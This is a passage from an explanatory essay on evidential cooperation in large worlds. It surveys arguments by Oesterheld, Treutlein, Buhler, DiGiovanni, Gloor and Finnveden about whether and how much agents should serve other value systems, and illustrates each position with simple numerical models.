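Oesterheld's reply concerns how common a person's values are before she takes account of having them. Treutlein's model depends on her belief after she does, and having certain values may be evidence that they are common. In one example, two types are equally likely beforehand, and the value each gets from resources grows with their square root. If each player expects half of the others to be of the opposite type, the best symmetrical compromise makes each 41% better off in expectation. If each expects only a quarter, each gives away a tenth of its resources and gains about 5%. The less common players expect the opposite type to be, the less they give and the less they expect to benefit from what that type gives. Treutlein finds that the gains shrink more slowly with logarithmic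 returns, where the first resources spent on a value system do even more good.

The players must also settle on the same compromise, although nobody actually bargains. Treutlein hopes that the Nash bargaining solution, which follows from plausible axioms, could be a focal point, an option that agents choose separately because each expects the others to notice it too. With uncertain types, it maximizes

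(x₁ − d₁)^p(1) × … × (xₘ − dₘ)^p(m),

where xₜ is what type t expects under the compromise, dₜ is what it expects without one, and p(t) is its prior probability. Using these probabilities as exponents means that relabeling half of a type's members as a new type, with the same values and options, does not change the result.

Treutlein uses *dependency equilibria*, a concept from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, to check whether rational agents could stick to such a compromise. In a dependency equilibrium, each player does as well as possible given what its own action indicates about the others' actions, whereas in a Nash equilibrium, each does so with the others' actions held fixed.

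He illustrates this with two equally common types. A cooperative act produces 2 units for each type, while a selfish act produces 3 for the player's own type and none for the other. If everyone's choices match perfectly and there is one other player, cooperation yields an average of 4 units for the player's type and selfishness yields 4.5. With ten other players, cooperation yields 22 and selfishness 18, so universal cooperation is a dependency equilibrium.

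Treutlein proves that any compromise that leaves no type worse off than it would be without cooperation is a dependency equilibrium. This includes the Nash bargaining solution, but also compromises in which one type takes nearly all the gains. Cooperation can therefore be rational in this sense on many different terms, so the players still need a focal point to choose among them.

The model also assumes that players know the full list of types, what each type values and the common prior, and that they know everyone else knows this too. Since the prior governs how types arise, players can be uncertain but not systematically wrong about how common each type is. Treutlein considers this a good starting point but is unsure how far ECL would break down without it. His equilibria also require all players to share beliefs about how each type will act, which he calls too restrictive unless something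 like repeated interaction or mutual simulation produces those beliefs.

He also assumes a finite number of agents, although he thinks a universe large enough for ECL is most likely infinite. He treats cooperation as a single commitment that later information will not change, whereas the point of delegation is that successors will learn more. The model therefore supports compromise between agents who are unsure which of several known types their partners belong to, but an agent who cannot list the types is in a worse position.

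### Knowing how to help

Even if a person knows as little about how common her own values are as about how common someone else's are, she may be much better at serving her own. Someone who wants to reduce suffering knows a good deal about what suffering is and how to relieve it, but if distant aliens care about beauty, she may have no idea what they find beautiful. Oesterheld's reply concerns the weights in the compromise utility function, but an action's score also depends on how much it achieves for each value system.

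In the earlier square-root model with two equally common value systems, k was the effectiveness of help for the other side's values, as a fraction of what their own holders could achieve. A civilization that allows for this and gives away a share x of its resources maximizes √(1 − x) + k√x, and the best choice is

x = k² / (1 + k²).

If k is 1/2, each side gives away 20% of its resources and they achieve about 28% of the gains possible with perfect understanding. If k is 1/5, each gives away 4% and they achieve about 5% of those gains. In the second case, an agent gives the other value system the same weight as her own and still spends 96% of her resources on her own values.

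Oesterheld acknowledges that unequal knowledge favors specialization, and that humans know much more about each other's values than about those of distant civilizations. But he doubts that cooperators have a strong advantage in serving their own goals, because people with different goals often need the same things, such as money and political influence. However, someone eventually has to use these resources, and to benefit distant civilizations she must know what they want. His point therefore supports saving resources for well-informed successors more than it supports trying to serve unfamiliar values now.

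The likely value of k depends partly on how much damage a small misunderstanding does. Yudkowsky argues that human values are fragile. In his example, an AI that understood almost all of them but left out boredom might replay one excellent experience forever. Oesterheld partly agrees, but thinks even this future would be much better than one full of suffering. He adds that his own values, which prioritize preventing suffering, may influence that judgment.

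Oesterheld also points out that a cooperator does not have to benefit any particular species. An attempt to help one group that slightly misses its target will benefit another if the values of evolved agents lie close together with few gaps, but it may benefit nobody if those values form small, isolated clusters. He sees clusters on Earth around religions, nations and political camps, but suspects that many of the gaps between them are historical accidents. For example, the Bible might have required fasting during Ramadan, and in a large enough multiverse some civilization's scripture probably combines the two traditions. This gives some reason to expect fewer gaps across the multiverse than on Earth, but he says that his sketches of where value systems lie have no factual basis.

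## The case for keeping to one's own values

An agent can accept the decision theory behind ECL and still conclude that she shouldn't change what she does. Jim Buhler argues for this in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, where "cause prio" means choosing which problems to work on. He agrees that every human should, in theory, cooperate with distant agents, but he thinks that in practice people who tried would be far more likely to set back their own goals than to gain from trade.

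Buhler wrote the piece in June 2023 and posted it later. He had not wanted to publish it because he disagreed with parts of it or thought they needed more justification, and his thinking has since changed. Even in 2023, he warned readers that he was probably stating his views more strongly than he held them.

### What Alice would need to know

Buhler's example is Alice, who wants to spend her career reducing s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. She hears about ECL and wonders whether to serve a compromise utility function instead. Buhler holds that this would make a real difference to what she does if and only if three things are true:

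1. A non-trivial number of the agents correlated with her have values different from hers.
2. She can find out what those values are and how common each one is among her correlated agents, and can derive from this a compromise utility function or at least some useful rules of thumb.
3. She knows of actions that serve the compromise better than pursuing her original goal would.

He admits that he hasn't thought carefully about whether such agents exist or whether Alice would know how to help them. He argues that she can't find out what they value. He thinks she should start by assuming this, and therefore that she best serves the compromise by doing what she would have done anyway. He calls this starting point the "no-big-deal prior".

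Advocates of ECL state the requirements differently. Nguyen, Aldred and Wasil, in *Cooperating with aliens and (distant) AGIs*, a draft introduction to the subject, also list three: very many agents with different values exist, our trying to benefit them makes them more likely to benefit us, and we gain more than we give up. They treat knowledge of others' values as only one of several factors that affect the size of the gain. They think it nearly impossible for humans to work out the exact values of an alien civilization, but are fairly confident of broad guesses, such as that cooperators tend to prefer more resources to fewer. On their account, Alice's ignorance makes cooperation less beneficial, whereas Buhler thinks it makes cooperation unlikely to be worthwhile.

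### Where correlation comes from

Buhler considers three arguments that could move Alice away from his starting point. The most direct, which he finds implicit in Oesterheld's paper, is that her correlated agents' values are roughly representative of those of all cooperators in the multiverse. Buhler grants that people have weak clues about what cooperators in general want, and Alice could apply those clues to her correlated agents if they were a representative sample.

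He argues that when two agents' decisions correlate, the most likely explanation is a common origin, such as shared genes, experiences or mental architecture. These also shape what an agent values. So if Alice learns that her decision correlates with another agent Alix's, she has strong evidence that Alix's values are not those of a randomly chosen cooperator.

The argument depends on how strict the conditions for correlation are. Buhler thinks two agents' decisions correlate only if the agents have compatible decision theories, have met compatible evidence, and process information so similarly that the same inputs lead them to the same beliefs about whether their decisions correlate. Humans process information erratically. A person might react differently to the same fact depending on their mood or who tells them about it, so even their own decisions on two different days might not correlate.

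He uses himself as an example. On an ambitious day, he would start from a strong presumption that his decision and another agent's are unconnected, look for reasons to revise it, and then calculate whether to cooperate. On a lazier day, he would decide the search was not worth his time, and defect.

To show that shared origin matters most, Buhler imagines Alice playing a prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game that poses the same conflict as the donation game. Alice plays after lunch, and her opponent is either herself before lunch or a randomly picked cooperator who shares no origins with her. Nearly everyone would bet that her decision correlates with her earlier self's, and Buhler thinks anyone who makes this bet has accepted his premise.

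That inference leaves out how many agents of each kind there are. Suppose an agent with Alice's origins has an even chance of being correlated with her, while an unrelated cooperator has one chance in 10,000. If there are a million unrelated cooperators for every agent with her origins, only about one in 200 of the agents correlated with her share her origins. Someone can therefore make Buhler's bet and still reject his premise. He could reply that one in 10,000 is far too high, and nobody has a good way to check that figure.

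Buhler also compares correlated agents to animals. Two animals that look and behave exactly alike usually have a common ancestor, since evolution produces such close likeness independently much less often. But Alice and an alien in a distant galaxy have no common ancestor, so any likeness between them, however close, must have arisen independently. The comparison works better for the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the universe keeps splitting into branches with a common past. Nguyen and colleagues expect people to correlate with many agents in nearby branches, but note that these agents may largely share our values, which would leave little to trade.

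They also give a reason to expect correlation without shared origins. Good reasoners should converge on the correct way to reason if there is only one, and successful agents should tend towards similarly effective methods even if there isn't. They acknowledge that others contest this. Convergence on a general method would also not meet Buhler's requirement, since two agents could still have different evidence or apply the method differently.

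### Could Alice predict the exceptions?

The next argument accepts the premise that many of Alice's correlated agents share her values, but it concerns only those who don't. These agents may be representative of cooperators in general, and Alice may be able to estimate how many there are relative to the agents who share her values.

Buhler doubts both claims. He thinks any agent whose decision correlates with Alice's must have reached it in one of a few specific ways, and he would find it very surprising if cooperators with all sorts of values were equally likely to do so. He concedes that this relies on intuition. Nguyen and Aldred are more hopeful. In *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a set of answers to common objections, they suggest that even a narrow set of partners might have values roughly representative of a larger group, such as all civilizations that arose by evolution,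 but they do not try to prove it.

Finally, Alice might trace the paths themselves and predict which values they lead to. Buhler thinks this would take extremely accurate simulations, because tiny differences can decide whether two agents' choices correlate. The results would apply only to her, and the effort would probably outweigh anything she stood to gain. He thinks cruder simulations would be worse than none. There are many more ways to promote something irrelevant than to get things right, so she would probably end up a "sucker" who gives and gets nothing back.

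The less an agent stakes on a crude guess, the less she can lose, so giving away 1% of her resources risks little. Buhler's stronger point is that she could also gain little. He concludes that researching and promoting ECL is not a priority. The Center on Long-Term Risk also says, in its *Overview* of work on ECL, that the topic is not currently one of its research priorities, but it gives no reason.

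### DiGiovanni's version

Buhler thinks DiGiovanni's essay on why ECL might not be action-guiding states the same case better. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists the essay under 26 December 2025, but that can't be when it was first published, because DiGiovanni had already linked to it on a forum by April 2025. Buhler cites it as a 2023 work published in 2024, and 2024 fits the evidence better.

DiGiovanni's doubts are mainly about humans and early AI systems, but he thinks they probably apply to advanced superintelligences too. In his model of decision-making, agents plausibly correlate much more with like-minded agents than with others. This is a weaker claim than Buhler's because it allows some correlation with everyone. In a later note, DiGiovanni wrote that the essay "basically holds up", but that he considers other topics more important.

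An agent's values could affect how strongly its decisions correlate with those of other agents. Alice asks how much each available act would reduce suffering, rather than choosing between "cooperate" and "defect" in the abstract, and her answer depends on facts about suffering. An agent who wants beautiful objects asks a different question and weighs different facts. Even if both use the same decision theory, Alice's conclusion is better evidence of what other suffering-reducers will conclude than of what the agent who wants beautiful objects will conclude.

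Nguyen and Aldred hope to avoid this with an abstract commitment to serve the combined values of everyone who cooperates. They think agents in very different situations could all recognize it as the same choice.

A commenter on their answers doubts that such commitments work for humans. Suppose Alice makes one, and later has the chance to do something concrete that would help others' values far more than her own. She must decide again whether to do it, and that decision is evidence about agents in the same concrete situation, who may be few and much like her. She could try to change her own values instead, for instance by joining communities that care about other things, but the commenter would be wary of changing irreversibly because of such an intricate argument. The commenter is not confident of any of this. But if the commenter is right, Alice can't avoid the problem of correlation by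 leaving the details until later.

### Do large numbers rescue weak correlation?

Oesterheld's point that many weak correlations can add up doesn't settle how much DiGiovanni's claim matters. An example in *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* (Nguyen and Aldred, 2024) shows why. Of a million agents, 10,000 share your values, including you. Each agent can either take $1 for its own values or produce $3 and divide it equally among the values of all million agents. Your choice raises the probability that another agent chooses the same by 0.002 if it shares your values and by 0.001 if it doesn't.

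If you take the dollar, the expected gain for your values is that dollar plus about $20 from like-minded agents who do the same, or about $21 in all. If you cooperate, only three cents of your own $3 go to your values, but like-minded agents add about 60 cents and agents with other values add $29.70, for an expected total of about $30. Cooperation is therefore better for your values, but if the influence on agents with other values were half as large, the total would fall to about $15 and taking the dollar would be better.

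The general condition is simple when the population is large. Let s be the share of agents who hold your values, and let g be the value that cooperating produces for each unit that a selfish act would produce. Let a be your influence on agents who share your values and b your influence on those who don't. Cooperation is better when

g × s × a + g × (1 − s) × b > a.

The size of the population cancels out. With s at 1% and g at 3, b must be at least about a third of a. If b is only a tenth of a, cooperation must produce about nine times as much value as selfishness. Nguyen and Aldred call the ratio between a and b highly contested. Nguyen believes it favors cooperation, but the two take no joint position.

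Buhler allows in a footnote that the gains might still be fairly large if the number of correlated agents is enormous or infinite, even if almost all of them share Alice's values. This is possible when returns diminish. Suppose that, in the earlier square-root model with two equally common value systems, agents correlate a tenth as strongly with the other side as with their own. Each should then give away 1% of its resources and can expect to be about 0.5% better off. If help for the other side is also a fifth as effective as it could be, the share to give away falls to 0.04% and the expected gain to 0.02%.

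Across an enormous population, 0.02% is a great deal of value. The same is true of any other small improvement in how Alice reduces suffering, because her making it is evidence that huge numbers of like-minded agents are making it too. The size of the universe therefore gives her no special reason to work on cooperation first.

### When the probabilities are not precise

Buhler assumes that Alice should fall back on her own values if she can't estimate anyone else's. Her ignorance might instead leave the choice open.

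On the standard Bayesian view, a rational agent can assign a single probability to any claim, however little she knows. DiGiovanni considers uncritical acceptance of this view one of the deeper mistakes of the rationalist community, the online community where much of the work on ECL appeared. The alternative is imprecise probabilities, which represent a belief as a range when the evidence isn't enough to settle on one number.

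Suppose Alice thinks that a partner's prevalence could be anywhere from 5% to 40%. She again chooses between X, worth 10 units to her own values, and Y, worth 30 to the partner's, where Y is better only if the prevalence is above 25%. At 5%, X scores 9.5 and Y scores 1.5, but at 40%, X scores 6 and Y scores 12, so neither option is better across the whole range.

If Alice were certain that the prevalence was exactly 25%, her options would be tied, and the smallest improvement to X would make it the better choice. But she has only a range, so when raising X from 10 units to 10.5 moves the flipping point to about 26%, she still has no clear reason to choose X. Using the midpoint of the range, 22.5%, would favor X, but nothing in her evidence supports choosing the midpoint.

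A rule called maximality permits any option unless some alternative is better under every probability in the range. Here it permits both X and Y. Critics object that the rule permits nearly everything. DiGiovanni replies that this follows only if one uses no other rule and applies maximality to an act's total consequences, and that one can still reject obviously evil acts on other grounds.

Under maximality, then, Alice may either keep to her own values or help her partner. She needs another rule to get a firmer answer. If she picks the option with the better worst case, she chooses X, which scores at least 6, while Y could score 1.5. If she minimizes her greatest possible regret, she also chooses X, because it could fall at most 6 units short of the better option, while Y could fall 8 short. But if she is more ignorant and the range runs from 5% to 60%, X could fall 14 short, and the regret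 rule selects Y, which helps her partner.

Alice also can't treat pursuing her own values as a neutral option whose consequences she understands. Nguyen and Aldred point out that if correlations matter at all, an agent's ordinary projects are also evidence about what distant agents do, with effects she can't foresee. They conclude that this ignorance is no worse for ECL than for other causes. They also consider a wager in which Alice acts as if the world were small, because she would know what to do only in a small world. They dislike this wager, and suspect that an agent who always bet on the world she understands would have to accept many other uncomfortable wagers.

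Buhler now finds it amusing that in 2023 he raised these worries about ECL while still keen on other speculative projects that rested on seemingly arbitrary best guesses. Reducing s-risks could easily be such a project.

Shared origin is a better reason for Alice to favor her own values, because it doesn't rely on ignorance. If Buhler is right about it, she knows that many of the agents she is correlated with share her values. But this helps her only if she can also show that her correlation with everyone else is weak. If that correlation could be anywhere from a hundredth to a half as strong as her correlation with agents who share her values, the range includes the threshold of about a third in Nguyen and Aldred's example, so she still can't tell whether to favor her own values.

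### Unawareness and best guesses

DiGiovanni's later essays concern *unawareness*, in which an agent has never thought of many possible consequences of her acts, or has thought of them only vaguely. He argues that unawareness leaves people who want to do good impartially, wherever and whenever the effects occur, with no non-arbitrary reason to prefer one act to another. For Alice, the missing possibilities would include value systems that nobody on Earth has imagined. She cannot estimate how common a kind of partner is, even as a range of 5% to 40%, unless she can describe that partner.

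He doesn't extend this to everyday choices. Someone about to eat a sandwich understands roughly what it will do to her and has eaten many before, so she can dismiss the thought that some unimagined mechanism will make this one kill her. Alice has no comparable experience of distant civilizations and only a rough idea of how their values would develop.

Moffett replies that the argument sets too high a standard for justified belief. As he reads it, DiGiovanni must show that nobody can justify believing that an act that looks better in the short term would still look better to an ideal evaluator in the long term. Moffett considers this hard to show because a belief can be justified without being true. He argues that some kinds of action might keep their value over time, even if actions in general do not. He adds that catastrophes and lesser events differ in their later effects. His reply supports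 preventing a catastrophe on Earth more than it supports any choice among the values of unknown aliens.

Another critic, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends acting on one's best guess. The critic argues that people can't put a limit on what they haven't thought of, even when eating a sandwich, but they decide anyway. Mathematicians often judge correctly that a conjecture is true long before anyone can prove it, so a judgment can be sound even if the person making it can't explain it. The critic also sees forecasts about dice, geopolitics and the far future as lying on a continuum, with no point at which forecasting stops being legitimate.

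The critic thinks it is reasonable to assume that unknown considerations cancel out on average. If someone hid two piles of objects and asked which was heavier, the critic would be surprised if they weighed exactly the same, but thinks it reasonable to expect no difference on average. A reader objects that this assumes what it is supposed to show. In the reader's example, there is already conflicting evidence about which pile is heavier when a light wind blows a little dust from one to the other. The dust is a reason to bet on the pile that gained it only if the earlier evidence balanced exactly.

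Acting on best guesses would free Alice from indecision, but it wouldn't necessarily lead her back to her own values. If the value systems she can't imagine cancel out, she is left with those she can name, and Oesterheld can again reply that she has no reason to think hers is the most common. She would also need a best guess about correlation, where the comparison with forecasting is weakest. Geopolitical forecasters find out whether they were right, and their record gives others a reason to trust their next forecast, but nobody has ever been able to score a guess about which distant agents decide as Alice does.

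## The case for limited cooperation with familiar values

An agent who finds Oesterheld's compromise too ambitious and Buhler's caution too strict could cooperate a little, and only with values she already understands. Gloor (2018) develops such a position in *Cooperation heuristics*. The essay is Part 2 of the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR* and follows Lukas Gloor's introduction in Part 1. He calls it half-baked and highly speculative, and offers its advice as what would follow if ECL worked rather than as what people should do.

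### Simple rules

Gloor thinks that consulting a detailed compromise utility function for every decision would be far too noisy and laborious. He would instead use simple rules, or *cooperation heuristics*. One example is to help other cooperators' value systems when you can benefit them considerably while giving up little, and to avoid hurting them when you would gain comparatively little. He considers this rule unlikely to go wrong, since it would be sensible even for people who reject ECL. But it is vague, and if everyone followed it, the gains from trade would be far below the maximum.

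Agents in different positions can share a simple rule, just as they can share the abstract commitment that Nguyen and Aldred propose. Gloor lists many ways in which cooperators differ, including how common their values are, their expertise and how mature their civilization is. Finnveden recommends rules like Gloor's for such unequal situations.

How large a benefit, and how low a cost? Finnveden derives a condition for when two large groups with different values can both gain. Let L₁ be the number of units that a member of the first group produces for the second group's values by giving up one unit for its own, and let L₂ be the same figure for the second group. Let r₁ be the influence that members of the first group think they have over the second group's decisions, as a fraction of the influence they think they have over one another's, and define r₂ likewise. If at least one group can adjust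 how much it helps, with costs and benefits in fixed proportion, a deal that benefits both exists when

L₁ × L₂ × r₁ × r₂ > 1.

In Finnveden's example, Alice wants paperclips but can make six staples with the resources she needs for one paperclip. Bob wants staples and can make either item with the same resources. Each type of agent thinks it has half as much influence over the other type as over its own. They can trade because the product of these ratios, 6 × 1 × ½ × ½ = 1.5, is greater than 1. The sizes of the two groups and the units of their utility functions cancel out. If each type thought it had only a tenth as much influence over the other as over its own, the two production ratios would have to multiply to more than 100.

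### Why only values from Earth?

Gloor would include only value systems observed on Earth. In CLR's introduction, he argues that the multiverse may contain very strange worlds, but that an agent who can't say anything substantial about them may as well ignore them. Earth is probably representative of some other worlds, just as a randomly chosen television channel probably resembles some other channels, so some distant civilizations should have value systems like those on Earth.

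The reason to help familiar values on Earth is that distant agents who reason similarly will probably help the values familiar to them. The people who hold these values on Earth are not necessarily partners in the compromise. Gloor thinks it highly debatable whether anyone's decisions correlate enough with those of other humans, and Earth may be too small to contain agents whose decisions are sufficiently correlated.

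Finnveden's 2023 recommendations, *Implications of ECL*, also treat values held by humans as a special case. If a human holds a value, evolution can produce minds that hold it, including minds very similar to our own, which strengthens the case for correlation. We can also serve such a value by supporting the people who hold it, avoiding conflict with them and listening to their advice. With aliens, we have to rely on basic guesses, such as that they would prefer access to more space.

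Gloor argues that leaving out unfamiliar values need not reduce the benefits of cooperation, even though it gives fewer agents a reason to join. Each new participant brings resources but also takes up some of everyone's attention, and finding out where one can help most takes much less time with three value systems than with three hundred. He thinks the gains come from shared priorities and differences in ability rather than from the number of participants, so he also rejects a wager on ECL based on scale alone. He concedes that an agent with unlimited computing power would do best to include everyone.

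A variant of the square-root model shows how much including an unfamiliar value system might add. Suppose there are four equally common value systems, and each civilization can serve its own and two others perfectly but is only a fifth as effective at serving the fourth. If all civilizations ignore the one they understand poorly, each value system gets √3/4, or about 0.433. If they include it in the best proportion, each gets √3.04/4, only 0.7% more. If learning to serve it even that well takes more than 1.3% of a civilization's resources, including it is not worthwhile. With perfect understanding, including it would add about 15%.

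Including a participant who has little to offer can also leave the others worse off. In an example by Treutlein, three players each get 3 units without cooperation, and two of them can get 5 each by cooperating only with each other. These two can also help the third player a lot, but the third can hardly help them. If all three adopt the Nash bargaining solution, the first two get 4.33 each and the third gets 5.67, so the first two have a reason to leave.

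This is a reason to exclude partners who contribute little, but unfamiliar partners may contribute a lot. Oesterheld also warns that looking for reasons to exclude others is evidence that they are looking for reasons to exclude you. Gloor accepts that civilizations full of completely alien value systems would keep to the values they know, and considers this reasonable and efficient.

### Shared priorities and rare opportunities

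Gloor distinguishes two ways of helping. An agent can work on a priority that her values share with several other value systems, even if it isn't her first choice. Or she can use her comparative advantage, doing what she is unusually well placed to do regardless of who benefits. The second approach can produce especially large gains, but it might lead her to do something neutral or even harmful by her own values, so she needs to be more confident that ECL works and that she and her partners are choosing carefully.

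Suppose an agent can choose among three projects. Her favorite is worth 10 units to her values, a shared project is worth 8 to hers and 8 to a partner's, and a third project is worth 30 to the partner's and nothing to hers. In one scenario, half of all civilizations hold the partner's values, face the same choice with the roles reversed, and choose as she does. In the other, all civilizations share her values. The table gives the average value per civilization, measured by her values.

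| Project chosen by everyone | Partner is real | Everyone shares her values |
|---|---|---|
| Own favorite | 5 | 10 |
| Shared project | 8 | 8 |
| Best for the partner | 15 | 0 |

The shared project has the highest expected value only if the probability that the partner is real is between 40% and about 53%. That range is narrow, but the project is the safest choice because it never falls more than 7 units short of the best option, while each of the others can fall 10 short.

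Gloor's preference for shared priorities is tentative. He thinks careful people might be able to use their comparative advantages well enough if they compare themselves with other people on Earth rather than guessing what unknown aliens are good at. He also recognizes that focusing on shared priorities is bad for value systems with unusual priorities. If everyone chooses projects that are merely good for the compromise, and nobody looks for the best ones, some value systems will predictably lose out. He therefore distrusts general claims that a project is good from the perspective of ECL, since someone in an unusual position may be able to do much more for a neglected value system.

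*Variance normalization* is meant to protect value systems that are hard to benefit. It rescales utility functions so that they all vary equally across the situations agents face. Suppose that half of all situations offer a gain of 10 for one value system, while only one in a hundred offers a gain of 10 for another. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 5 for the first and about 1 for the second. Dividing each gain by its standard deviation makes the common gain count as 2 and the rare gain as about 10. An agent who finds the rare opportunity should therefore take it, even if that means giving up several common ones. If both functions were instead rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the two gains would count the same.

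Treutlein cites an argument by William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord that this rescaling gives every value system an equal chance of changing which option comes out best, under fairly strong assumptions of ignorance. But he rejects it as a way to choose a compromise, because it can leave a participant worse off than no compromise would. In his example, player 1 can give up 1 unit so that player 2 gains 3, while player 2's only alternative to acting selfishly would hurt them both. The two utility functions have the same variance, so they count equally, and their sum is highest if player 1 makes the sacrifice and gets nothing back.

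Gloor's ideal method would avoid this result because it further adjusts the weights until all value systems gain about equally. He asks readers not to attempt that method, which would require predicting what partly irrational agents across the multiverse will do. Even the simpler rescaling requires knowing how often distant civilizations can help each value system, so an agent who keeps to familiar values would still need much of the information it hoped to do without.

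### Gloor's practical procedure

The version he proposes for humans starts with a list of value systems observed on Earth. The agent weights each by how many of its supporters are seriously interested in ECL and how influential they are. She then makes the weights more equal where they reflect founder effects, such as the accident of who started a movement. Surveys of people's moral intuitions could help her estimate how popular each value system would have been without those effects.

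Next, she finds out which projects each value system favors, for example by talking to people who hold it. To avoid having to study every less familiar value system, she uses a lottery to decide whether to study each one, with a probability that depends partly on how common it is. If the lottery selects a rare value system, studying it makes her unusually well placed to help it. She also drops projects that set value systems against each other and looks for projects that are good for almost everyone but nobody's first choice. She gives extra weight to any value system that loses a lot from these changes.

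She then works mainly on whatever she can do best compared with other people interested in ECL, and draws lots if several projects qualify. Gloor also suggests spending an hour each month thinking about how to help one randomly chosen value system, because the first small efforts often achieve the most. Finally, the agent checks her plan against Oesterheld's recommendations to catch anything crazy.

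Many of these steps rely on intuition. Gloor admits that the procedure may not produce any gains from trade, given everything that could go wrong, and he is not convinced that ECL has strong practical implications. He hopes that people who sincerely try to be impartial will give any particular value system too much weight as often as too little. But in the earlier model, errors in opposite directions cancel only in part, and mistakes that all humans make would not cancel among humans at all.

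### Finnveden's recommendations

Finnveden applies ECL mainly to two groups of longtermists, people who give great weight to the far future. Upside-focused longtermists want to create a lot of good, while downside-focused ones want to prevent what is bad, usually suffering. The groups work on different things, but members of both have thought about ECL in similar ways, which he thinks makes the argument for cooperation more robust. He recommends that they help each other when a little effort achieves a lot, choose their work somewhat less by their values and more by comparative advantage, and avoid benefiting their own side in ways that considerably harm the other.

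He favors comparative advantage more than Gloor does, but his proposal is narrower. Each group can ask the other what would help, and the two groups already share many concerns.

Finnveden is unsure how much weight each side should give the other's values, since a person's decisions may correlate less with those of people who hold different values. He settles on at least 10% of the weight each side gives its own. As in the earlier square-root example, a weight of exactly 10% means giving away only about 1% of one's resources.

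He also advises people to devote fewer resources to struggles between value systems. If a supporter of faction A works on something that both A and B value instead of fighting B, this is evidence that B's supporters elsewhere, who face the reverse choice, will do the same. He doubts this matters much now, because he doesn't see important contests, such as those between AI companies or between the United States and China, as conflicts between such value systems.

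Unlike Gloor, he gives some weight to alien values, though he would be surprised if ECL justified giving them more than half the weight of one's own. One application is making AI systems from Earth more likely to cooperate with alien civilizations, even if those systems do not share human goals. His best guess is that ECL makes this work 1.5 to 10 times as valuable as it would otherwise be.

Finnveden also considers giving more weight to preventing suffering because more aliens may share that concern, though he has thought about this option least. If ten times as many agents share your idea of suffering as share your idea of a good future, but your decisions correlate half as strongly with theirs, work against suffering becomes five times as valuable. Nobody has a good way to estimate either ratio. Finnveden expects future agents to know much more about which value systems exist, so he would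 leave most of these decisions to them.

### How much to give when the partner may not exist

The square-root model can also compare different amounts of generosity. As with the three projects, either half of all civilizations hold the partner's values and do exactly as the agent does, or everyone shares her values and whatever she gives away is wasted. If all civilizations give away a share x of their resources, her value system gains

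½(√(1 − x) + √x) − ½

in the first case and loses

1 − √(1 − x)

in the second. Giving is worthwhile if the probability that the partner is real exceeds the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss.

| Share given away | Gain if the partner is real | Loss if not | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.207 | 0.293 | 59% |
| 10% | 0.132 | 0.051 | 28% |
| 1% | 0.047 | 0.005 | 10% |

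Giving 10% captures 64% of the gain from an equal split and risks less than a fifth of the loss. If the partner has a 50% chance of being real, 10% is exactly the best share to give, with an average gain of about 0.041, while an equal split produces an average loss of about 0.043. If that chance is only 20%, giving 10% loses value on average, and the best share is about 1.2%.

These results depend heavily on diminishing returns. Under the square root, the first resources spent on a value system do far more good than later ones, and the break-even probability for a small gift x is roughly √x. A gift of one part in 10,000 is therefore worthwhile if there is a 1% chance that the partner is real. By the same reasoning, some gift is worthwhile for any partner with a probability above zero, however far-fetched, which is a reason to distrust the model for very small gifts.

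Real projects often use up resources before they produce any benefit. If a civilization must spend 5% of its resources learning what its partner wants before it can help, a 1% gift achieves nothing. A 10% gift still helps, but the initial spending raises the break-even probability from 28% to 37%. Familiar values have an advantage because their supporters can explain what they want using few resources.

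With linear returns, where value is proportional to resources, small gifts have no advantage over large ones. Suppose each civilization can produce m units for its partner's values by giving up one unit for its own. If everyone gives a share x, the agent's value system gains ½(m − 1)x if the partner is real and loses x if it isn't. The break-even probability is 2/(m + 1) for any x. It is 50% if m is 3 and 18% if m is 10, and if m is 1 there is nothing to gain.

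Limiting cooperation to a small share of her resources therefore protects an agent only when returns diminish steeply. Gloor's rule, to help others considerably when she gives up little to do so, protects her better because it limits her to cases where m is large. Giving away 1% of her resources on poor terms would not follow this rule.

The table's figures also depend on the assumption that real partners always do as the agent does. If her giving raises the probability that partners give by only ten percentage points, but everyone who shares her values still acts as she does, giving 10% leaves her value system slightly worse off even when the partner is real. Giving 1% still helps, but the gain falls to about 0.002 and the break-even probability rises to 67%.

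Finally, the table assumes that equally many civilizations are at stake in both cases. If there were ten times as many in the case where everyone shares her values, the loss would be ten times as large, and the break-even probability would be about 80% for the 10% gift and 51% for the 1% gift. With half as many in that case, the figures would fall to 16% and 5%.

### Robustness or another bias?

Cooperating only with familiar values makes an agent less likely to be mistaken about what those values recommend. If an upside-focused person chooses a useless project for the sake of downside-focused values, people who hold those values can correct her, though they can't tell her how common their values are elsewhere or whether distant agents who hold them make decisions the way she does.

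The restriction does little harm when an agent is choosing between projects that each serve one familiar value system. In the earlier example, the agent can name ten value systems that together cover a fifth of cooperators. Leaving out the rest doesn't affect her choice among the ten, and there may be little she could have done for the others anyway.

Ignoring values that an agent can't describe does harm when some options would help almost anyone. Suppose the ten value systems she can name have a combined prevalence of 20%. One project is worth 1 unit to each of them, while another is worth half a unit to every value system, perhaps because it saves resources for better-informed successors. Weighted by prevalence, the first project scores 0.2 and the second 0.5. If she counts only the value systems she can name, she picks the first and gets less than half of the achievable value.

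The weights among familiar values are also uncertain. Gloor's correction for founder effects can offset some accidents of human history, but surveys of humans can't reveal which moral intuitions people have only because they are human. Finnveden suggests giving more weight to a value system if it is less common among supporters of ECL on Earth than among those elsewhere, though he calls any such adjustment speculative. The restriction to familiar values is also convenient for people whose own values are popular on Earth.

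Familiarity with a value helps least in judging whether our decisions correlate with those of agents who hold it. Finnveden argues that if minds like ours hold a value here, similar minds elsewhere probably do too, and that our decisions may correlate with theirs. Buhler would expect most of the agents who correlate with someone to share her own values, and the values of the others to be hard to predict. If he is right, a downside-focused person could understand upside-focused values perfectly and know that they are common throughout the universe, but still have little reason to expect the agents who hold them to reciprocate her cooperation.

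## Mistaking one's own values for everyone's

If Buhler is right about shared origins, many of the agents correlated with someone share her values. An agent could also believe this by mistake, because her own values seem natural to her and she has never met anyone from another civilization. Projecting her values or ways of reasoning onto others is not always an error. If she knows nothing else about minds in the universe, her own mind is still one example, though it is hard to say how much weight it should get.

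### The false-consensus experiments

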